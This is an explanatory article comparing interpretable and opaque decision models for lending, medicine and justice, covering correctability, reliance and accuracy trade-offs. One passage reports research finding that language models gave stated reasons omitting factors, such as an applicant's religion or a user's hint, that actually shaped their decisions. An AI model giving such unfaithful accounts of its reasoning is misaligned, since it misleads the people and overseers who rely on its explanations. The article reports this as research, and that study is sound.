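# Interpretable and Opaque Decision Models: Human Correction and Trust

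## Interpretable and opaque decision models

A decision model is a learned model whose output decides a case or advises the person who decides it. A bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, a hospital to judge which patients need a bed, and a tax office to choose which returns to investigate. "Learned" means that a training algorithm fitted the model's details to past cases with known outcomes, instead of a person writing them by hand. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) describes this formally. Some unknown process links the description x of a case to its outcome y, and the algorithm searches a family of functions for one that approximates the process. The choice of family matters because people can read the functions in only some families.

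An interpretable model is one whose whole computation a suitably trained person can read and follow, so the computation itself serves as the explanation. An opaque model is one whose computation people cannot follow because it is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. People usually explain an opaque model's output with a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that such an explanation is an approximation. It may not match how the model reached its output.

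### Five interpretable kinds

The simplest kind is the point score, which gives whole-number points for facts about the case:

A loan applicant gets 2 points for a missed payment in the past year and 1 point for having been in their current job for under a year. The lender refuses the loan at 3 points.

Physicians have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand, and an algorithm can also learn them from data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a complete learned example, five lines long, that estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. For example, two or more prior arrests add one point, and being 40 or older at release subtracts one. A total of 1 means a 50% risk, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

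A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first rule that fits the case settles it:

> If the applicant has defaulted before, refuse. Otherwise, if debts exceed half of income, refuse.
> Otherwise, lend.

A decision tree branches instead. Each branching point holds a question about one input, and each path ends in a "leaf" that holds the output:

> Missed payment? If no, lend.
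> If yes, is income above 30,000? If yes, lend; if no, refuse.

An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs:

The model looks up the contribution of income in one table and of missed payments in another, adds them, and refuses if the total is too high.

Finally there is the symbolic formula. The usual way to learn one is symbolic regression, an algorithm that searches through possible mathematical expressions for one that fits the data:

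> Score = 3 × debt ÷ income − 0.1 × years in the current job.
> Refuse if the score exceeds 1.

Symbolic models are interpretable models made of explicit rules, formulas or program steps whose symbols have a stated meaning. They include point scores, rule lists, readable trees and formulas. Additive models are a borderline case because their parts are curves learned from data, although anyone can print those curves as tables. Additive models are also where it is easiest to see what a fault in a model looks like.

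### An additive model at work

The general form of an additive model is

$$g(E[y]) = b_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here y is 1 if an applicant defaults and 0 otherwise, so its expected value, E[y], is the probability of default. The intercept b₀ is the starting score. Each f_j is a shape function, the curve or table that gives one input's contribution at each of its values, and each f_ij does the same for a pair of inputs. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns its shape functions by adding up many small decision trees. After training, each shape function serves as a lookup table, so a prediction takes only a few lookups and a sum.

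The link function g converts the probability to a scale on which contributions can be added. For yes-or-no outcomes, that scale is log-odds. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 50% risk has log-odds of 0, higher risks have positive log-odds, and lower risks have negative log-odds. Log-odds can take any value, whereas a sum of contributions used directly as a probability could fall below 0 or above 1. A score s converts back to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

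An invented loan model has two inputs and no pair terms. Its intercept is −1.0. A missed payment adds 0.9, which multiplies the odds of default by about 2.5. Income falls into five bands, from lowest to highest. The lender refuses anyone whose risk is above 40%.

| Income band | Contribution | Risk, no missed payment | Risk, missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | +0.6 | 40.1% | 62.2% |
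| 2 | +0.2 | 31.0% | 52.5% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 18.2% | 35.4% |
| 4 | −0.1 | 25.0% | 45.0% |
| 5 (highest) | −0.4 | 19.8% | 37.8% |

An applicant in the fourth income band with a missed payment scores −1.0 + 0.9 − 0.1 = −0.2, a 45% risk, and the lender refuses the loan. An applicant with the same missed payment but a lower income, in the third band, has a 35.4% risk and gets the loan. This oddity is easy to see in the table, where the contribution of income falls steeply up to the third band, jumps in the fourth, and drops again in the fifth.

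Real credit models can look much like this. Lipton (2016) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American scoring company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression is an additive model in log-odds, with one weight per input. According to the paper, FICO used binned values of inputs such as debt ratio and number of late payments. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) applies the EBM form of the equation to the same task.

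Odd bumps also appear in real models. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, trained an EBM to predict where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model's curve for groundwater showed lower risk where the water was very shallow, which contradicts the physics. The training data held only 21 sites with water that shallow, and only two of them had slid. The researchers suspect that something absent from the data, such as soil type, had kept the other sites in place. The curve shows where a bump is, but judging whether it is an error takes domain knowledge, meaning what experts know about the subject apart from the training data. The bump in the fourth income band, for example, might be correct, since that band might hold many people with unsteady earnings.

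AUC, the usual measure of accuracy, will rarely reveal such a bump. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two applicants from the table went on to default, with scores of −0.2 and −0.8, and three repaid, with scores of −0.5, −1.1 and −1.4. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so subtracting 1 from every score lowers all the predicted risks without changing the AUC. A fault that affects few cases also barely changes it. The well-known pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die fits Lipton's warning that AUC gives little assurance of acceptable behaviour.

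### Complexity and secrecy

Boosted trees are the standard opaque model for data in tables. The algorithm trains one tree, then trains each new tree to reduce the errors that remain, and the prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs. The boosted model that Hsiao and colleagues built for comparison had 100 trees, each up to eight questions deep. Their EBM may well have contained more trees, since its settings allowed up to 5,000 rounds with one small tree per input in each round. The EBM is readable because each of those trees uses a single input, so all the groundwater trees add up to one groundwater curve. Trees for pairs of inputs combine into two-way tables in the same way. In the boosted model, a question about groundwater can sit below questions about elevation and shaking, in a different arrangement in every tree, so a person can't look up the effect of groundwater in any one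 place. The boosted model had the better AUC, 0.92 against 0.88.

Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps, and the numbers in between need not correspond to anything with a name. A concept bottleneck model is a partial exception, because it first predicts concepts named by people and then decides from those alone. Language models are very large neural networks trained to predict text, some with billions of parameters or more. Given a loan file as text, a language model can return a decision with fluent reasons, but the fluency is little evidence that the reasons are accurate. Lipton notes that explanations trained to resemble human ones may fail to describe the decision faithfully, however plausible they sound.

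A model can be secret without being too complex to understand. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. By contrast, anyone can inspect every weight in an open-source neural network, but the weights explain very little. *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* adds technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, since an applicant may not understand a model that is clear to a statistician.

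European law already distinguishes disclosing an algorithm from explaining its decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment, describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court held that the customer has a right to learn which personal data were used in the decision and how. A company that claims trade secrets must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. But handing over the algorithm alone does not count as an explanation. The court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. The lender would then have to tell the applicant in the fourth band that it would have approved the loan had they earned less.

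### Degrees of interpretability

A decision tree with 5,000 leaves is symbolic, and each question in it may be clear, but nobody can follow the whole tree. Lipton argues for this reason that no family of models is inherently interpretable, and that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than a compact neural network. This seems right, and it means that whether a particular model is interpretable depends on its size and who is reading it.

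Even the big tree can be easy to check for a single applicant. If it is well balanced, each applicant passes through only about 13 questions on the way to a leaf, and a person can check those in a minute. Rudin argues similarly that even if a model has hundreds of refusal rules, a single rule that fits the applicant is a sufficient reason for the refusal. This works well for the applicant but poorly for whoever maintains the model, because a mistake about income could be in hundreds of leaves, and one applicant's path shows only one of them.

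Readable parts can also mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk can give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age or infancy. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that systems joining neural networks to explicit rules are interpretable only if their reasoning stays within a bounded complexity and their symbols keep the meaning that people intend.

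Interpretability is hard to measure. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a survey that asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output and about how the formula behaves as one variable moves through an interval. The share of correct answers is a direct measure, but a laborious one to obtain. Billa and colleagues, who compared 16 methods on 216 datasets, used proxies such as the number of nodes in a tree, and acknowledged that no such count allows a fair comparison between a tree and a curve.

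### Targeted corrections

People want to be able to read a model in large part so that they can correct it. Lipton observed in 2016 that interpretability researchers had written little about contestability, which is people's ability to challenge the reasoning behind a decision and have the decision changed if that reasoning proves false. The corresponding idea for the person responsible for a model is a targeted correction, a change that removes a stated fault in every case the fault affects and leaves the model's other behaviour as it was. Any unintended change in behaviour is a side effect. Five tests follow from this definition.

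1. Someone can locate the fault. In the loan model it is one entry in one table, the −0.1.
2. Someone can make the change at that place, here by typing in another number.
3. The change reaches every affected case. Every applicant in the fourth band gets the new contribution, including those without a missed payment, whose risk was too high even though they got their loans.
4. The change spares all other cases. No applicant in another band uses that entry.
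5. Someone can check that the first four hold. With two inputs, the ten risks in the table above are the entire model.

The correction depends on how the fault is stated. If the fault is stated as "the fourth band carries more risk than the third", one entry is wrong. If it is stated as "risk should never rise with income", the fifth band is also wrong, because −0.4 is slightly above −0.5, and the correction has to include it.

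Interpretable models do not automatically pass the five tests. Hsiao and colleagues found their groundwater error in two places, the curve for groundwater and the table that pairs groundwater with the strength of shaking, so editing only the curve would have failed the third test. They also argue that post-hoc methods can reveal such errors but cannot correct them. This is true of the explanations these methods produce, which only describe the model. Retraining or otherwise changing the opaque model might still correct the errors, and the same tests apply to those changes.

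### Trust and appropriate reliance

A corrected model can still lead to bad decisions if its users ignore it, or follow it when it is wrong. Calling this a question of trust is imprecise because the word has several meanings. Lipton notes that if trust means confidence that the model performs well, then accuracy is enough and interpretability adds nothing. Trust might instead mean knowing which cases the model gets right.

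*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of work on pilots, ship crews and plant operators, drew a distinction that later research has mostly kept: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". Trust is the expectation that a person or machine will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose. Reliance depends on trust but also on other factors, such as workload and self-confidence, so an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Relying on automation too much or too little can do harm. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

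Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call the two ways of missing it over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting right advice. Neither the rate of agreement nor the final accuracy is enough to tell them apart. Imagine 100 loan recommendations, of which 80 are right. One officer follows all of them and makes 80 correct decisions. A colleague follows 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, overrides the rest, and also makes 80 correct decisions. The first officer over-relied 20 times. The second over-relied 10 times and under-relied 10 times, and needs quite different help. (In real lending the count is harder, since an applicant whom the bank refuses never gets the chance to repay.)

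A bank that surveys its loan officers about their trust in the model will learn something about their attitudes but very little about whether they catch the wrongful refusals in the fourth band. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the relation between trust and reliance as non-linear. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's stated willingness to rely on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less.

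## Deciding whether a decision needs an interpretable model

In the mid-1990s a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. On one of the project's datasets they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use on real patients.

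The reason was a rule that another of the project's models had learned: patients with asthma are less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the new model was supposed to help decide who needed hospital care, and sending asthmatic patients home would have put them in great danger.

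The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as dropping asthma from the inputs or retraining without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what other faults like it the networks had. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive especially aggressive care, and a network that had learned this would recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as one weight with the wrong sign, which anyone could change.

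Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which has 46 inputs for 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. On the 4,352 test patients, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.843, a random forest (an average of many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the data) had 0.846, and an additive model with pair terms had 0.858. The 1990s networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the additive model roughly matched them.

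The additive model had also learned the asthma pattern, in a single term that a person can redraw or delete. It gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as well, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too. So the worry about other faults was probably justified. But nobody in the 1990s had recognised these two faults even though the project had readable models, which help only if someone reads them carefully.

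The AUCs also need careful interpretation, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and got the same treatment as the training patients. Asthmatic patients in the test data therefore also died less often, so a model that rates them as low-risk will score slightly better than a corrected one. Testing on more records of this kind would not have revealed the fault.

### Rudin's argument

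Rudin's case for interpretable models, the best known, has five steps:

1. In a high-stakes decision a model's errors can do serious harm, so people need to be able to find them.
2. People cannot find the errors of an opaque model by reading it, so they turn to post-hoc explanations.
3. Those explanations cannot be completely faithful. One that reproduced the whole computation would itself be a readable model, and nobody would need the opaque one.
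4. When the data are tables of meaningful inputs, a careful analyst can usually build an interpretable model that is about as accurate as an opaque one.
5. So for high-stakes decisions nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well.

Rudin suggests the conclusion as a possible legal rule. She also suggests a weaker rule that would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so companies would at least have to try those methods.

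Few people dispute the first step. The second is too strong, because people can also find errors by testing a model's outputs, as some of the evidence below shows. The third is true but proves less than it seems to, since an incomplete explanation may be good enough for a particular purpose. A lot therefore depends on the fourth. If an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, even a small advantage in finding faults is reason enough to prefer it. If it is less accurate, someone has to weigh the faults it would expose against the extra errors it would make.

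Rudin gives two further reasons that don't depend on explanations. One is that people often have to combine a model's output with facts the model lacks. COMPAS, the re-arrest score, leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly. The other is that people are more likely to make mistakes when using complicated models. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 or so answers that COMPAS needs, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). This is a good reason to use few inputs, but a published point score with 130 items would have the same problem.

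One practical objection is that interpretable models can take more work to build. Rudin replies that in high-stakes decisions an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Companies also say that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that people can improve a well-designed score only by improving what it measures. That seems right for credit, where paying off debts makes someone a better risk, but less so for fraud, since anyone who learns that the tax office checks claims above €5,000 can claim €4,900. But the tax office can keep its model from the public and still let its own staff read it.

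### How explanations go wrong

One common kind of post-hoc explanation is a simple model that imitates the opaque one. If the two agree on 90% of loan applications, the explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is among them. Even if the two models always agreed, they could do so for different reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce many of the predictions. The resulting explanation to a defendant would be "you are high-risk because you are black", even though the original model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS.

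Feature attributions, another kind of explanation, assign each input a share of the responsibility for an output. SHAP does this by averaging how much the output changes when an input's value becomes known. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the model and fits a simple linear model to the results. Both methods are usually hard to check because nobody knows the correct attributions for an opaque model.

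In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) got round this by applying the methods to an EBM, whose importances they could calculate exactly. They compared the rankings of inputs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. A general-purpose version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME levelled off at about 0.63 however many samples it had, and the overlap they report implies that only about six of its top ten inputs were in the true top ten. Some of this disagreement may come from different definitions of importance, and a ranking for a whole population is weak evidence of how good the explanation is for one person. But an EBM is an easy case, and there is no obvious reason to expect better results on a model with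 more complicated interactions.

Language models can state reasons for their own outputs. The same model writes both the reasons and the answer, often giving the reasons first, so they are not quite post-hoc explanations. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such reasons reveal how the model decided, using seven language models from 2025 and decisions about hiring, university admissions and loans. For the loans, they used up to 2,500 synthetic applications, made two versions of each that differed in one respect, and compared the decisions.

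Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants with a majority religion. When the decision changed, the stated reasons mentioned religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the same debt-to-income ratio was described as a decisive problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Two other models favoured applications in a formal tone by 3.3 and 4.4 points. Across all three tasks, the unmentioned effects the researchers found ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. A loan officer reading these explanations would have had no hint of the problem, though newer models may behave differently.

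Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints, such as an answer the user seemed to favour. When a hint changed the answer, the share of responses that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) similarly reports that 55.4% of cases had an acknowledgment only in the notes and 0.5% only in the answer. The exact rates depend on how researchers classify the responses, and Young notes that three methods gave rates as much as 12.9 points apart for the same responses. A bank's customers, and often its staff, see only the final answer, so they may miss acknowledgments that appear only in the notes.

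All this is good evidence against relying on explanations to find a model's faults, but weaker evidence against opaque models themselves. Arcuschin and colleagues discovered the effect of religion by changing applications and seeing how the decisions changed, without looking inside the model. The same approach would have shown whether the pneumonia networks had learned the asthma pattern. But it tests only the factors that someone thinks of. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model suggest factors, which widens the search, but they acknowledge that the method will miss any that the language model doesn't suggest. The pneumonia researchers had the same worry about pregnancy and anything else they hadn't thought of.

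### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin's theoretical reason for expecting accurate interpretable models to exist is the Rashomon set, named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Take a family of models F, and let L(f) be the error of a model f on the data. For a small margin ε, the Rashomon set is

$$R(F, \varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le \min_{f' \in F} L(f') + \varepsilon \,\}$$

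In words, the set contains every model whose error is within ε of the best one's. For Rudin's argument, F has to include both opaque and interpretable models. Many different functions can fit a finite dataset almost equally well, so the set is often large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. This isn't certain, because a million networks that recognise faces equally well might all be impossible to interpret. The argument gives a reason to look for an interpretable model, but only measurement can show whether there is one.

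For example, in the heart study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten models on a 2022 American health survey of 442,067 people to identify those who had ever had a heart attack. The best AUC was 0.8440. If error means 1 − AUC and the margin is 0.002, the set contains six of the ten models, including an EBM at 0.8430. With a margin of 0.005, it contains all ten, including plain logistic regression. Models in the set can still disagree about individuals, so choosing between them takes domain knowledge.

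The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. With all 39 inputs, every model scored about 0.89. Two of them were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which are often consequences of the condition the model is meant to detect. Removing these two lowered each model's score by about 0.05, roughly fifty times the gap between the EBM and the best model.

Other comparisons of additive models on single datasets give mixed results:

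| Prediction | Additive model's AUC | Best opaque model's AUC | Cost in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.858 | about 0.86, neural network | about 0 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | 0.7833 | 0.7835, boosted model | 0.0002 |
| Past heart attack (Bin Tareaf and colleagues) | 0.8430 | 0.8440, tabular foundation model | 0.001 |
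| Sideways ground movement (Hsiao and colleagues) | 0.88 | 0.92, boosted trees | 0.04 |

The additive model behind the hospital readmission result has 4,456 terms, far too many for anyone to read as a whole. Making a model easier to read can also worsen its predictions. When Caruana and colleagues replaced the continuous inputs of their pneumonia model with ranges that doctors had chosen, such as ages 55 to 63, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

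Single datasets can be unrepresentative, and researchers choose which ones to publish. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept the 51 that they judged to be realistic prediction tasks on tables. They tuned the models heavily. One of their measures is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than a given model's, averaged over datasets, so lower scores are better. EBMs scored 14.4% and linear models 30.6%. Three kinds of boosted trees did better, with CatBoost at 7.6%, LightGBM at 8.3% and XGBoost at 9.1%.

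These figures imply that an EBM's error is very roughly 8% higher than CatBoost's. On a task where CatBoost has an AUC of 0.860, the EBM's would be about 0.849. The boosted trees also won more often. Erickson and colleagues give each method an Elo rating, as in chess. EBMs are rated 1,292 and LightGBM 1,532, so an EBM should beat LightGBM on about one dataset in five. These EBM results come from averaging many EBMs, and a single readable one would probably do a little worse.

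Earlier comparisons were more favourable. Billa and colleagues describe *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) as strong evidence against a trade-off. Several researchers from that study had earlier compared five kinds of additive model with six standard methods and found no strict trade-off, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. These findings are compatible with the TabArena results, because an additive model can lose on average and still win on many datasets.

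There is less evidence on short rule lists and sparse trees. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age, sex and number of past offences, predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match a good boosted model. Billa and colleagues tested an algorithm that finds provably optimal sparse trees, but they compared it only with other interpretable methods. On their 79 classification datasets, no method was consistently best, and methods designed to produce small models took much longer to train. On 137 regression datasets, where the output is a number, EBMs and symbolic regression did best.

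Meanwhile, opaque models have improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them artificial. It can then take a new table of past cases and predict new cases without further training. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.854 for one such model, TabPFN, and 0.828 for XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for these models, reports that they usually beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. At the end of October 2026, Cheng, Gao and colleagues reported in *TabAbax* (2026) that their own foundation model had a rating of 1,676 on TabArena, which placed it 11th out of 99.

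These gaps suggest that on small and medium-sized tables the best opaque models now outperform EBMs by a few percentage points on average, a larger advantage than when Rudin wrote, though the gaps can't be combined exactly because the datasets and measures differ. The advantage also varies widely between datasets. In the heart study, the two foundation models, both older than the current leaders, did not do meaningfully better than the EBM, and the stronger one took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people while the EBM took a tenth of a second. Many survey answers are simple categories whose effects probably add up. In the earthquake data, the height of the ground, the depth of the water and the strength of the shaking probably combine in more complicated ways, which would explain the larger gap.

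A test on a fixed dataset can also miss an advantage of readable models. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by 1% at most. The large improvements came when people read the models, noticed data errors and false assumptions, corrected them and retrained the models. This is one case from someone with a stake in the argument, but the leaky inputs in the heart study are the same sort of problem.

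### Images, free text and raw signals

Rudin's claim about accuracy is limited to inputs that mean something by themselves, such as income. The brightness of a single pixel in a chest X-ray does not. If the patient stands slightly to the left, the pixel values change while the diagnosis stays the same, so a table of each pixel's contribution would be useless. Sound recordings and heart traces have the same problem. In free text, the effect of a word such as "denies" depends on the words after it. Neural networks do well on such data because they build their own intermediate quantities, which people find hard to interpret.

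Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and TabArena leaves out images and text because simple methods for tables may no longer be a sensible choice for them. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow, for example, because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. Networks of this kind were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. A person can read the final step, in which the network adds up the similarities, and this is real progress towards a readable model. But a person still can't follow the whole computation, because opaque layers calculate what counts as similar.

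Sometimes people can turn such data into meaningful inputs first. The readmission model, for instance, used summaries of doctors' notes alongside laboratory results. A lender could have a language model extract a few facts from an applicant's letter, have staff check them, and feed them to an additive model. The lender would have to measure whether this loses too much information, since that depends on the task.

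### Is tested reliability enough?

Some philosophers think the demand for interpretability is misguided even in medicine. Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often rely on treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and it is still unclear how lithium steadies people's moods. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because there was evidence that they worked. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma similarly argued in 2021 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque model if the process that produced it is reliable, as shown by validation, tests of robustness, its past record and expert knowledge. They add that knowing an output is reliable isn't enough to determine what a doctor ought to do with it.

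This argument refutes the claim that nobody should ever act on something they don't understand. But the evidence for a drug usually comes from a randomised trial, which compares patients who receive the drug with patients who don't. The evidence for a decision model is usually its accuracy on old records, and the pneumonia networks would have scored best on that test. A trial might have exposed the asthma fault, but only by sending asthmatic patients home, which is why the researchers wanted to find such faults beforehand. London's comparison therefore supports only the few opaque models that have gone through something like a drug trial.

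Average reliability can also hide poor results for particular groups. At the threshold that Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose, their EBM detected 89.0% of past heart attacks in men but only 75.4% in women. But XGBoost had almost the same gap, so the EBM's readability had not prevented the problem, and the researchers found it in both models by counting errors. Reliability testing works well for groups that someone thinks to check. It also gave some reassurance about the future, because all ten models did almost as well on the following year's survey without retraining.

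Another objection is that human experts are opaque too. A doctor may not know why a patient looks ill, and a loan officer may give a reason that came to mind only after the decision. This is true, and it is a good reply to anyone who would reject an opaque model in favour of unaided human judgment. The model is in some ways easier to examine, since nobody could give a loan officer 2,500 pairs of nearly identical applications to see whether religion makes a difference. But a fault in a bank's model affects every applicant at every branch, many more people than one prejudiced officer deals with. The objection also doesn't answer Rudin's main point, because the opacity of human experts is no reason to choose an opaque model when a readable one is just as accurate.

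### Four questions that settle the choice

Whether a decision needs an interpretable model depends on the stakes, whether anyone can check the outcomes, whether the training data match the intended use, and the measured gap in accuracy between interpretable and opaque models. Legal duties to explain decisions may narrow the choice further.

Stakes come first because they determine how much the other answers matter. If a bank uses a model to decide which customers to remind by text and which by email, a hidden fault will do little harm, and the bank can use whichever model works best. A hidden fault can do more harm in a model used to decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed, especially if people who are refused have no easy way to appeal.

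When the stakes are high, testing can replace reading the model only to the extent that outcomes reveal its mistakes. A hospital that uses a model to predict tomorrow's demand for beds can check every prediction against the actual demand a day later, so it will soon notice if the model starts to fail. A lender waits years to learn whether borrowers repay, and if its model wrongly refuses everyone in the fourth income band, repayment records won't show the mistake because those applicants never receive loans. To find it, someone has to read the model, or the lender has to approve some of those applicants as an experiment.

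A mismatch between the training data and the intended use is the strongest reason for a readable model. The pneumonia records described patients after doctors had decided how to treat them, but the hospitals wanted to use the model before that decision. A lender has a similar problem if it trains a model on customers its old rules approved and then uses it on everyone who applies. In such cases the measured AUC doesn't show how well the model will work in use, and part of an opaque model's lead may come from patterns that won't hold there. It can be worth giving up several hundredths of AUC for a model in which experts can look for those patterns.

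Finally, the analyst should measure the accuracy gap on the task itself, since published gaps range from zero to 0.04 or more. This requires building a model of each kind, tuning both well and comparing them on several splits of the data. The opaque model is a useful benchmark even if nobody deploys it. If it is much more accurate, the analyst should find out why, because the readable model may lack a pair term that could be added, or the data may include a leaky input that should be removed from both models.

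If a gap remains, it helps to count the cases it affects. Suppose 1,000 of a lender's 10,000 applicants would default, and the opaque model catches 620 of them while the additive model catches 600 with the same number of refusals. At €5,000 per default, the additive model costs the lender €100,000 more. The lender can compare this with the likely cost of faults that it would find in the additive model but miss in the opaque one. With numbers like these, many lenders should choose the additive model. A hospital that reads chest X-rays will often face a much larger gap, and it can check many of the results against later diagnoses. It has good reason to use an opaque model if it tests the model on its own patients and machines. Rudin describes a network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from one type of X-ray machine. The researchers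 who built the network noticed the problem even though it was opaque.

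## Building expert knowledge into scores, curves and decision trees

Anyone who knows about lending will object to the fourth band of the loan model's income curve. They could change the number after training, or they could state what they know beforehand so that training never produces such a curve. The second option requires someone to turn each statement into a constraint, which is a restriction on the models the algorithm may choose.

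| What the expert says | Constraint |
|---|---|
| "Applicants often get this question wrong." | Leave the input out |
| "These two questions measure the same thing." | Give points to one of them at most |
| "A missed payment never makes anyone safer." | Its points can't be negative |
| "Risk never rises with income." | The income curve may only fall or stay level |
| "Debt matters more to people on low incomes." | Allow a pair term for debt and income |
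| "The curve should look roughly like this." | Penalise distance from the expert's curve |

### Inputs and points

Lenders already do much of this by hand. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes the usual way of building a credit scorecard. Analysts choose inputs using domain knowledge, regulations and simple statistics such as the share of missing values. They divide each input into bins and may drop an input whose bins don't behave as they should. Finally, they convert the model to points so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If that number is 20, the log-odds contribution of 0.9 for a missed payment becomes a loss of 0.9 × 20 / ln 2, or 26 points.

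Binning constrains the model because everyone in a bin gets the same points. Merging the top three income bands before training would remove the bump in the fourth, but it would also stop the model from learning any real difference among those bands.

A common way to get whole-number points is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights. This can do damage, since any weight below 0.5 rounds to zero. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, search the whole-number scores directly. Their method, RiskSLIM, solves

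$$\min_{\lambda \in \mathcal{L}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right) + C_0 \cdot (\text{number of inputs with points})$$

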